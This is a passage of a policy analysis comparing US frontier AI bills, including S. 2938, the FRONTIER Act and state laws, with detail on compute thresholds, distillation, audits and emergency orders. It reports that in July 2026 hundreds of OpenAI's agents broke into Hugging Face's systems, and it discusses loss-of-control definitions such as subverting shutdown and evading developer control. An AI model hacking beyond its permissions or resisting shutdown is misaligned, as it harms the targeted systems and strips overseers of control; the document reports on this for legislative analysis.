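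Loss of control and scheming are the more important additions. MIRI had complained that the 2024 framework ignored models that cause harm when nobody intends it, and S. 5616 did little to correct this. Hawley and Blumenthal put the problem first on their list, but their definition of loss of control is very broad. It covers subverting a shutdown mechanism, deviating from an operator's rules, and operating outside the intended scope. A shoe shop's chatbot that helps a customer with algebra homework has arguably done the last two. Because the definition would cover routine behavior by every model on the market, the department would have to decide for itself which cases matter.

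Harm to labour markets raises a different problem. A test can show how well a model does bookkeeping, but it can't show how many bookkeepers will lose their jobs, because that depends on the price of the model and on what thousands of employers decide. S. 2938 also has no equivalent of the baseline in S. 5616, and it is hard to think of one for employment. (Read literally, the clause also requires civil liberties, competition and labour markets all to suffer together. The drafters presumably meant any one of them.)

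Loose definitions do limited damage as long as the worst result of a test is an unfavourable report. They would do much more if Congress later made the same list the conditions for a licence. A regulator that could reject a model for threatening jobs could reject almost any useful model. The 2024 framework avoided this problem by limiting its licence to four security threats.

### A minimum fine

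S. 2938 sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day and no maximum, whereas S. 5616 would have capped fines at $1 million a day. Under S. 2938, a company that withheld a single dataset for ten days after the department was entitled to it would owe at least $10 million, even if the delay was an honest mistake. Under S. 5616, officials could have fined it a token sum. Unlike S. 5616, S. 2938 has no prison sentences.

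Biometric Update wrote that the fine would hurt even the largest companies and would probably stop them from treating it as a cost of doing business. At the minimum rate, a full year of violations would bring $365 million in fines. That would ruin a small developer, but a company that expected to earn billions from a model might pay it. Deterring the largest companies therefore depends on fines well above the minimum, and the bill gives no guidance on when to impose them or who decides the amount.

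The fines avoid one flaw of S. 5616, under which a dishonest developer was safer if it never notified the government. The 2025 bill makes refusing to take part a violation, and the developer owes the fine whether or not it releases the model.

### Permanent rules and nationalisation

Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight and then update it at least once a year. If the department took its full 90 days to set up the programme, it would have nine months left to test the models, analyse the results and write the plan.

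The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and "regulatory oversight structures" based on the test results. It would also propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing continuously, and to keep the rules effective as training methods became more efficient. The Secretary could suggest a new agency. The sponsors were therefore still pursuing the ideas in their 2023 framework, but they wanted evidence gathered before any licensing began, and Congress would have to pass another law before anyone needed a licence.

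The most contentious clause concerns artificial superintelligence. If it seemed likely to arise, the programme would have to develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The department could only propose such measures and would have no power to seize a company.

The bill defines superintelligence broadly enough that the clause could apply sooner than the term suggests. A system qualifies if it can work autonomously for long periods in open-ended settings, match or exceed human performance across most kinds of mental work, and potentially change itself in ways that could escape human control. Because matching human performance is enough, the definition covers much of what other writers call human-level AI. It also covers systems that someone could easily modify to have these characteristics.

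The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but the ban on deployment has no end date. The ban would also start on the day of enactment, up to 90 days before there was a programme to join. A court would be unlikely to fine a developer for failing to join a programme that didn't exist, but companies would be risking fines of at least $1 million a day.

### Is testing a form of regulation?

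Hawley argued that the risks of AI were growing "unchecked and underreported" and that Congress should not let national security, civil liberties and labour protections "take a back seat to AI". Blumenthal accused companies of rushing unsafe products to market. He wanted a federal body to examine the models and give the public the information it needed. The bill does little to inform the public, because the reports go to developers and Congress and nothing requires the department to publish them.

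Supporters of stricter AI laws liked the bill. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) called it "an exciting step" with only "a handful of small issues". The post praised the bill mainly as a foundation, an institution that would help the government keep up with a fast-changing technology. Hawley later told a reporter that the bill was "pretty modest" (Raw Story, *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, 2026).

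Coyle, who writes about chemical security law, disagreed. He accepted that the bill gives the department no formal power to oversee developers, but argued that compulsory disclosure backed by fines makes it a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into an active one. AGORA's entry for the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) instead classes the bill as applying mainly to the government. Most of the text does instruct the Secretary of Energy, but Coyle is right that the bill regulates developers, because they must surrender their most valuable trade secrets before they can sell a product.

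His prediction is weaker. He notes that nothing in the bill prohibits the department from regulating, but a federal agency needs authority from Congress to make binding rules, and the lack of a prohibition does not grant that authority. The only rule the bill expressly mentions is the new definition, which Congress would have to approve. Congress would have to vote again before the testing program could become a licensing system.

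Daniel Ho of Stanford University, quoted in Biometric Update, argues that testing before release is important but cannot find every risk, so the government also needs reports of what goes wrong afterwards. S. 2938 defines an adverse incident at length but does not require anyone to report one.

### Support since 2025

The bill gained little formal support in its first months. By mid-2026, the *S. 2938* page on LegisLetter, an unofficial tracker, listed two cosponsors, Connecticut Democrat Blumenthal and a Tennessee Republican. Only one of the 28 members of the Commerce Committee, where the bill was pending, had signed on. The House appears to have no companion bill.

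In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September, writing to congressional leaders to ask for a vote on S. 2938. They argued that such incidents had removed any doubt about the danger and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

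The incident is good evidence that agents should be tested, and it fits the bill's definition of loss of control. The bill would have let the department demand access to the agents and warn OpenAI about them, but not order the company to stop using them.

On 30 September Hawley chaired a hearing on rogue AI agents, where he argued that developers should face the same liability as other manufacturers, as Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. The following week he announced another bill, with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat like Blumenthal. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they fail to take reasonable precautions when they know, or have reason to know, that an agent can hack. Liability would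 depend on the developer's knowledge and precautions rather than on training compute. The two bills would work well together, since a developer with an Energy Department report describing its agent's hacking abilities would find it hard to claim it didn't know about them.

S. 2938 will expire when the 119th Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will control the next Congress, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), so Hawley would have to reintroduce the bill from the minority, or Blumenthal could become its lead sponsor.

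## Which models the thresholds would have covered, and how each could be updated

If Congress had passed S. 2938 when Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025, the Energy Department would have had very few models to test. By public estimates, only xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 clearly exceeded the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, and one other model may have. The lower thresholds in the advocacy groups' drafts would have covered dozens of models.

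Most AI companies do not publish their training compute, so outsiders mostly rely on estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute. Epoch bases these estimates on a company's hardware, training time or costs when it can, and otherwise on the model's test scores.

### The same models under each threshold

The 10^24 column below uses the lowest threshold in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft, which is also the start of Tier 3 in Gladstone AI's example. The 10^25 column uses the threshold for ControlAI's training licence and Gladstone's Tier 4. The 10^26 column uses the threshold in Biden's order, the 2024 Senate framework, S. 5616 and S. 2938.

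| Model | Training compute | Source of the figure | Above 10^24? | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | Standard formula | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Estimate, low precision | Yes | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Meta's published inputs | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Estimate, low precision | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
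| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Estimate, speculative | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Estimate, high precision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10^26 | Estimate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 (late 2026) | No public estimate | None | Very likely | Very likely | Unknown |

A "yes" means only that the model exceeds the compute threshold. The Center for AI Policy's draft had a grandfather clause for existing systems, as Mowshowitz noted, so GPT-4 would not have needed a permit merely to stay on the market. The Beyer–Eshoo bill and Dean Ball's draft have no column because their thresholds were based on users and spending.

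A threshold of 10^25 would have covered many more models than one of 10^26. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models at or above 10^25 and another 22 that it could not rule out. It gave figures for 25 of the 33, and only Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 had figures above 10^26. The 33 include models from Mistral, Inflection and the Saudi oil company Aramco, so a licence requirement at 10^25 would have reached well beyond the few companies that senators had in mind.

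Grok 3 was also the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26. xAI released it in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked Biden's order and after S. 5616 had expired. As far as outsiders can tell, neither threshold covered any model on the market while the order was in force or the bill was pending. That fits the apparent aim of exempting existing models and covering the next generation, although xAI would have had to report the Grok 3 training run before release.

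The estimates would be a poor basis for enforcing a law. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations for Claude Opus 4, and the legal threshold falls in the middle of that range. When Epoch AI checked its test-score method against models with known totals, the average error was a factor of 2.2. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which matches the first row of the table, the method gave 2.0 × 10^25, about three times the real total. That estimate was above ControlAI's threshold, while the real total was below it. Developers such as Anthropic know their true figures, but a regulator would need company records or cloud bills. S. 2938 entitles the Energy Department to request records only from developers of covered systems, so the department might never contact a developer that had privately decided its model was just below the threshold.

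Even rough estimates of training compute are missing for the newest closed models. In the second half of 2026, Epoch AI still gave Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which lists its publications up to early December 2026, includes a test of GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, the leaders of its capabilities index, but no estimate of their training compute. One reason may be that scores are a poor guide to training compute when a model also uses a lot of compute to answer. Epoch AI had already given up on estimating the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their scores for that reason.

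The best models of 2026 need not be far above 10^26, because a better model is not always a larger one. Companies do have much more compute than before: OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold between 2023 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. But Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, and evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. The other companies had put much of their compute into experiments to find more efficient training methods.

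### Growth and efficiency

Two trends make a fixed threshold go out of date, and they call for opposite corrections.

The first is that developers keep using more compute. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. For a run the size of GPT-4's, one year of growth gives:

2.1 × 10^25 × 5 ≈ 1.05 × 10^26

The same increase takes about 11 months at the sixfold annual growth at the top of Epoch AI's range, and about 14 months at the fourfold growth at the bottom. Actual releases fit this range well. xAI released Grok 3 about 23 months after OpenAI released GPT-4 and used about 22 times as much compute, which is growth of almost exactly fivefold a year. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security described 10^26 as above nearly every model in use. Five months later xAI released Grok 3, which used more than four times that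 much compute.

A threshold that stays at 10^26 will therefore cover more and more models. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above it by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. An Energy Department team that could study three models closely would need a very different approach for 200. These projections assume that the trend continues, but Grok 4 was only slightly larger than Grok 3. Epoch AI also counts only new training runs, so a law that treated each fine-tuned version as a separate model would cover many more.

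New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier models, has a partial remedy. As Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn explain, the law covers only models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. As chips get cheaper, ordinary models fall below the cost condition and drop out of the law. At Heim and Koessler's low estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, the cost condition is already stricter than the compute condition, and the effective threshold is about 1.4 × 10^26 operations.

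The second trend is that developers learn to get the same results from less compute. Suppose efficiency improves threefold a year, so that each year a given level of capability takes a third as many operations as the year before. After three years, a capability that once took 10^26 operations takes:

10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the result is:

10^26 ÷ 6^3 ≈ 4.6 × 10^23

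The threefold annual reduction is close to the rate MIRI gave in 2024, a halving every eight months, which works out to a factor of 2.8 a year. The sixfold reduction is a deliberately fast assumption. After three years at the slower rate, a developer could match a model from the 10^26 class with fewer operations than the 70-billion-parameter model in the table used. At the faster rate, the developer would need fewer operations than the 8-billion-parameter Llama used, which is below even the Center for AI Policy's threshold of 10^24. A cost condition makes this problem worse, because efficient models are also cheap.

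How an official should update the threshold therefore depends on its purpose. To keep covering only the world's largest models, the official would have to raise it fivefold a year, to about 1.25 × 10^28 after three years. To keep covering models with a particular dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a weapon, the official would have to lower it to 3.7 × 10^24 over the same period. The two figures are more than 3,000 times apart, so no single threshold can serve both purposes.

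S. 5616 covered five specific threats, which do not become less dangerous because newer models are larger, and this favours lowering its threshold over time. S. 2938 focuses more on loss of control and superintelligence, which would probably appear first in the most advanced models, so there is a better case for raising its threshold. The sponsors did not state in either bill which approach they wanted.

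### What counts towards the total

A threshold can also go out of date without anyone changing the number, because developers change how they train.

When governments first adopted compute thresholds, pre-training took about 99 per cent of a model's training compute. By 2025, industry observers put the share used for later stages at 10 to 20 per cent, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). This is the Carnegie essay mentioned earlier, co-written by Dean Ball, who drafted the transparency statute. Much of the increase in the later stages' share came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the developer's software rewards successful attempts.

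A model that used 9 × 10^25 operations in pre-training would fall below the threshold if later stages made up 1 per cent of the total (9.1 × 10^25), but above it if they made up 20 per cent (1.1 × 10^26). S. 5616 would probably have counted every stage, while Biden's order left the question open. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft counted the "final training run", which probably meant the run that produced the finished model rather than earlier experiments. But a company's lawyer could argue that the final run was the reinforcement learning alone, in which case the draft would not cover most large models.

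Ball and Ramakrishnan report that many people in the industry expect reinforcement learning to drive more of the progress while using much less compute than pre-training. If they are right, two models with the same total compute could differ a lot in what they can do, depending on how their developers divided it between stages, and even a perfect count of the total would not show the difference.

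When another company fine-tunes a model, it is unclear whose operations count toward the threshold. The two Senate bills differ on this, as described earlier. S. 2938 covers companies that fine-tune a model only if they make substantial changes. Epoch AI counts all variants of Llama 3.1 405B as one model, and it expected the EU to take a similar approach unless a change significantly affected the risk. That seems the best rule, but it requires someone to judge the risk, which drafters had hoped to avoid by using compute.

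Distillation is harder. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher" model, so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities cheaply. Take a teacher with a trillion parameters that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. It writes 5 trillion tokens of text, and the developer trains an 8-billion-parameter student on them. The student's total depends on the rule:

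- The student's own training takes 2.4 × 10^23 operations.
- With the computation the teacher used to write the text, at about two operations per parameter per token, the total is 1.02 × 10^25.
- With the teacher's own training as well, it is 2.1 × 10^26.

Under the first rule, the student model is below every threshold in the table. Under the second, it is just over the threshold for needing a licence from the regulator ControlAI proposed, and under the third, it is a covered model under the bills in Congress. The Senate bills do not mention distillation, and most courts would probably apply the first rule. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that New York's law covers models distilled from covered ones, while California's 2025 law on frontier models does not address them.

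The last gap concerns computation after training. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a problem at length before it answers, and does better when it has more time. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. Epoch AI thinks o1-mini was probably trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, so it would probably not have been covered by ControlAI's licence or the Senate bills.

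Counting the operations a model performs for its users would make the total depend on how much they use it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 to run its products, so the effect would be large. The distinction between training and use could also disappear if developers build models that keep learning after release, because running such a model would also train it.

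Developers can also combine models. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether dozens of small models working in parallel are really less dangerous than one large model. S. 5616 applied its threshold to each model. S. 2938 defines an AI system as a "model, program, or tool", so officials could perhaps treat a program built from several models as one system and add up their training compute. But running a hundred copies of the same small model would not increase that total, because the developer trained it only once.

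### Who may change the definition

All these problems make the update clause important. The four main proposals differ in how much an agency could do without Congress.

The 2024 framework, which was only a starting point for a bill, called for regular re-evaluation of its definition. It could hardly settle who would have the final say, because the four senators had not yet chosen a regulator.

S. 5616 would have required the Secretary of Commerce to send Congress recommended changes, "if any", at least every two years, based on what models could do to increase the bill's five risks. This was a sensible basis because it would have directed attention to capabilities and allowed the Secretary to recommend dropping the compute threshold entirely. But the recommendations would have had no legal effect. If training efficiency tripled each year, a model that needed 10^26 operations would need 1.1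 × 10^25 after two years. By then Congress would only have received a report, and it would still have had to write and pass a bill to change the threshold.

Under S. 2938, which has been in committee for more than a year, the Secretary of Energy may write a new definition as a formal rule at any time, but the rule takes effect only if Congress approves it by joint resolution. This is better than a report because the legal text is ready and members need only vote yes or no. Like a bill, the resolution must still pass both chambers and get the president's signature. S. 2938 does not set a deadline for a vote or limit debate in the Senate, so the resolution could sit in committee indefinitely.

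The Center for AI Policy's proposal would have let the agency change the thresholds through ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then issues a final rule. This is much faster than legislation, but still not quick. The Commerce Department proposed its reporting rule under Biden's order in September 2024 and had not finished it four months later, even though the rule kept the order's 10^26 threshold.

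The group defended this clause in an online discussion of its draft, presumably the 2025 version. One critic objected that the draft wrote too much technical detail into the statute, including the figure of 10^26 in some places. The critic thought the law would at first cover many models that nobody had meant to regulate and later, as methods improved, might miss the dangerous ones. The group replied that section 6 expressly allowed the head of the agency to change any of the technical thresholds, and gave improvements in efficiency as a reason to do so. It had also planned a senior post devoted mainly to keeping up with the technology.

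The group was plainly right about the numbers. The critic then argued instead that the draft's methods of regulation might also go out of date, which is a better objection. An agency can replace 10^26 with 10^25, but it can't turn a permit for training into a rule about how companies run their models unless Congress lets it. Another participant replied that Congress could always pass a new law, and that no draft could be expected to foresee everything. That seems fair for the basic design of a law, which elected members ought to choose. It is less persuasive for the threshold, because developers can change their methods several times during one Congress.

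The drawback of direct rulemaking is that unelected officials decide who must obey the law, which matters more when the duties are heavy. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft would have made it a felony to train a high-concern model after being refused a permit, so an agency that moved a threshold could have changed which conduct might lead to prison. Congress could have rejected a new threshold, but the agency could have come back with a slightly different one. The yearly review of the high-concern thresholds was also mainly a means of tightening them. The agency would have had to check by 1 September whether each threshold was adequate and fix any that was not. Mowshowitz wanted it to check also whether each threshold was still necessary, so that it would relax rules that no longer made sense.

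Weil and colleagues want definitions that officials can update "quickly, regularly, and easily". This seems right for a duty to report or submit to tests, because a mistake creates some paperwork for a company and the agency can correct it. Congress has good reason to keep more control over a licence backed by prison sentences. It could let the agency move the threshold within a stated range, for example between 10^25 and 10^27, and require a congressional vote for any change beyond that. It could also let the agency raise a threshold immediately but make it wait before lowering one, since only lowering it imposes new duties. None of the four proposals included such a compromise.

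### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan think better update clauses would not solve the problem, because compute is becoming a less useful measure of risk however well the threshold is updated. They would rather apply the law to companies that spend heavily on frontier AI, for example those that spent more than $1 billion on it in the previous calendar year or plan to in the current one.

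They compare AI developers to banks, which the law supervises as a whole because a failure in one part of a bank can make its products dangerous overnight. Regulators can approve drugs separately because a drug stays much the same after it leaves the factory, but an AI developer constantly changes its models and their safeguards. Some risks also have little to do with any particular model. For example, a spy might steal a new training method, or an employee might sabotage the system the company uses to detect dangerous behaviour.

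Regulating companies also removes the question of when a changed model becomes a new one. Under a model-based law, a developer needs to know whether its latest fine-tuned version requires another notice. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead let the company divide its work into models however it liked, but have it report at regular intervals on any important new capabilities it has found, and report major decisions in between.

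They also object to using dangerous capabilities instead of compute as the trigger for regulation, because a company regulated only after finding a dangerous capability would have a reason not to look for one.

A company might try to avoid a spending threshold by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already deal with this by treating businesses under common control as one. They count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, so such an attempt would be easy to notice. Their answer is convincing for large American companies.

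Ball and Ramakrishnan have less to offer on capable models from developers that spend little. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company trained with unusually little compute, showed how close such developers can get to the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they lack a very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier, though they recommend large investments in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. Gains in training efficiency also weaken a spending threshold. If efficiency triples each year, a $70 million training run would cost $2.6 million after three years, and a small laboratory could repeat it without coming near the $1 billion threshold.

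Weil and colleagues prefer compute thresholds to company thresholds for now, provided lawmakers combine them with other measures. They think a threshold should be clear, measurable and verifiable, and should correlate with the risk. Compute meets these criteria reasonably well if it is used only to decide which models deserve a closer look. A false alarm then leads to one unnecessary evaluation. A compute threshold also identifies a well-funded newcomer's first large model before training starts, whatever the company has spent in the past. Gaps in the definitions also matter less, because a filter need not catch every dangerous model if the law has another way to reach the rest. The Future of Life Institute would reach them by letting any of several thresholds bring a system under the law.

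The two sides' positions are closer than their labels suggest. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept as a sensible intermediate step a law covering every developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 operations or spent at least $100 million on the compute for one. The law would apply to everything such a developer does, including its work on small models like o1-mini. Most arguments over how to count compute would also become unimportant. xAI passed 10^26 by a wide margin with Grok 3, so under such a law it would not matter whether its next model fell slightly above or below the threshold.

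## Federal drafts of 2026 that combine compute with company size

Two House drafts from 2026 set thresholds for both compute and company size. A developer had no duties until it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and the extent of its duties then depended on the company's size. The drafters took this pattern from state laws.

### The state pattern

California's SB 53 covers frontier models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers must report safety incidents, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The revenue threshold exempts smaller developers from the most expensive paperwork.

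New York's RAISE Act follows much the same pattern. The $100 million cost condition described earlier appears to come from a version before the final amendments. Illinois went further and will require annual independent audits from 2028. A Utah bill, HB 286, used California's two figures, but it died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

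Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws. Rebecca Kern of The Capitol Forum, a policy news service, therefore expects a federal bill modelled on them to meet less resistance from industry.

### The Great American AI Act draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Its rules on frontier models closely followed the state laws, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank.

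The draft used the 10^26 threshold and defined a "large frontier developer" much as the states did. Unlike the states, it counted a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million, so a small laboratory could have trained a model above the threshold without having to report any incidents.

Frontier developers would have had to publish a report with each new model, covering its intended uses and any risk assessments. They would also have had to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger. California has the same 15-day deadline, but New York and Illinois allow only 72 hours.

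Large developers would also have had to publish a safety framework and hire an independent verification organisation, a private auditor licensed by the government. The auditor would have checked whether the company complied with the law and whether its safeguards were adequate. The first review would have been due within a year of enactment, and further reviews every six months after that.

In exchange, for three years states could not have enforced laws that "specifically" regulate the development of AI models, though they could still have regulated how companies offer and use AI. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that many state laws do not clearly separate development from use. States could probably still have enforced a rule on how companies offer chatbots to the public, but perhaps not one requiring companies to train those chatbots differently.

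The draft also covered research funding, teacher training and layoffs caused by AI, so up to eight House committees could have claimed jurisdiction over it. Obernolte and Trahan split it up. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven bills with most of its contents cleared the House Science Committee in July. The safety rules went into a separate bill.

### Company size in the FRONTIER Act

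Obernolte and Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. The bill has one compute threshold and three levels of developer. Developers at each level also have the duties of the levels below it.

| Level | Who reaches it | Duties added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report with each new or substantially modified model; incident reports within 72 hours |
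| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months | A published safety framework, which the company must follow; a yearly audit; registration and a fee; reports on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

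The bill counts operations more clearly than its predecessors did. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. (The copy on Trahan's website prints the number as "10✖26", which would be 260 operations, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives 10^26.)

It is less clear whether a start-up that fine-tunes another company's frontier model becomes a frontier developer. The bill adds the compute used for fine-tuning to that of the original training run, so the start-up's version would probably be a frontier model, but the start-up could argue that it did not itself train one with that much compute. The question matters less than it did under S. 5616, because the start-up would only have to publish a report and give notice of incidents.

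The spending test covers development, training, security and evaluation for any kind of AI, and includes spending by affiliates. Its lower figure, $1 billion over 36 months, is the same as in Dean Ball's draft, but the FRONTIER Act would cover a company much sooner after it crosses the threshold. Ball's draft applied only once audited accounts were available, whereas the FRONTIER Act has companies check whether they meet the test on the first day of each month. Once the law has been in force for a year, a company that crosses the threshold in mid-February becomes a large developer on 1 March and must publish its framework by 30 May.

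Unlike the earlier compute tiers, which classified models, these levels classify companies. Suppose two developers each train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. One is a new laboratory that has spent $900 million and earned $20 million over three years, so it has only the duties in the first row. The other has spent $12 billion and earned $6 billion, so it has every duty in the table, even if the models are identical. If the second company then trains a model with 10^28 operations, its duties stay the same. In Gladstone AI's example, more compute would have moved the model into a stricter tier. Saxena reported that the FRONTIER Act's obligations depend on what a system can do, but none of the three definitions measures capability.

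A developer must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to move up a level. There are good reasons to ask more of large companies, since they can afford permanent auditors and their models usually reach more people. But a laboratory that spends $15 billion on a powerful model and uses it only for its own research has no sales, so it would stay at the lowest level. It would not have to report on the risks of internal use, even though it uses the model only internally. Ball's draft avoided this problem by using only a spending test.

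The bill also does not go as far as the compromise that Ball and Ramakrishnan accepted, under which one large model would make all of a company's activities subject to the law. A company's safety framework has to cover its frontier models but not a small model like o1-mini, so arguments about how to count compute would still matter.

### Audits and assessments

A yearly audit would check whether a large developer had followed its own framework. This would close a gap in Ball's draft, which did not separately require companies to follow their frameworks. The Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for what the frameworks contain.

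A very large developer would need an assessment of whether its framework and safeguards were good enough. A company could pass the audit by keeping modest promises and still fail the assessment.

The standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The harm must come through one of three routes:

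- help with biological, chemical, nuclear or similar weapons, or with cyber weapons, that is not publicly available;
- a cyberattack or serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight;
- the model evading the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a verifier estimates that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage, an expected harm of $100 million. The model would pass if its expected benefits were $1 billion but fail if they were $50 million. The bill therefore allows greater danger from models that are expected to be more useful. Weighing harms against benefits is reasonable in principle, but the estimates would be very uncertain, and the developer would have a strong incentive to be optimistic about the benefits.

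The developer would choose the verifier, which raises the common concern that auditors will be lenient to keep a client. The bill partly addresses this. Verifiers would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold an unfavourable one. Commerce would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier had warned about the problem.

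Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promoted this model of verification, praised the bill for making verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. The bill would hold them accountable almost entirely through licensing. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence.

The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it had responded, or planned to respond, to a report, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether the response was adequate. But the bill sets fines only for failing to hire a verifier, withholding information or not filing reports, not for having inadequate safeguards. Fathom also saw this weakness and asked for government powers to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

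### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could order any frontier developer, whatever its size, to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power goes well beyond those in S. 5616 and S. 2938.

The condition may be looser than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Because a catastrophic risk is only a risk of disaster, a literal reading requires the risk to exist now but does not require the disaster to be close. A court might, however, give "imminent" its ordinary, stricter meaning.

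The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. In an urgent case, the Secretary could issue the order first. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The company would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. Before the provisional order expired, the Secretary could replace it with a final order lasting 90 days, and could renew that order with a new finding each time.

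A company could challenge a final order in federal court, but it could challenge a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. It might therefore have to keep a model switched off for six weeks before a judge could consider whether the evidence justified the order. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

An order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. This addresses distillation, although the bill does not count the teacher's compute towards a student model's total. Published weights remain a problem, as under S. 5616, because an order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly working with them.

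The power over internal use would have been relevant when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but the Secretary would still have had to find a risk of harm as large as the bill requires, such as a cyberattack causing more than $1 billion in damage. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and a sponsor of the bill, responded to the incident by asking for new language on containing AI systems.

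A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give shutdown powers to the Department of Homeland Security. Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) explains that this bill, too, combines a test for the system with a test for the company. The system must have taken more than $100 million of computing to train, and a company offering it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it the year before. A new model might therefore not be covered during its first year, unless officials treated it as part of an older system. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and OpenAI had not released the model behind the July attack.

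### Thresholds that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act would let an Under Secretary of Commerce raise, but not lower, the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation.

The 10^26 minimum makes sense if the aim is to keep small companies outside the bill's coverage as chips get cheaper. It fits poorly with the bill's other instruction to set thresholds that cover the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk and take account of more efficient training. The Under Secretary might find that efficient models below 10^26 were dangerous but have no power to cover them. Officials would then have to ask Congress for a new law, as under S. 5616.

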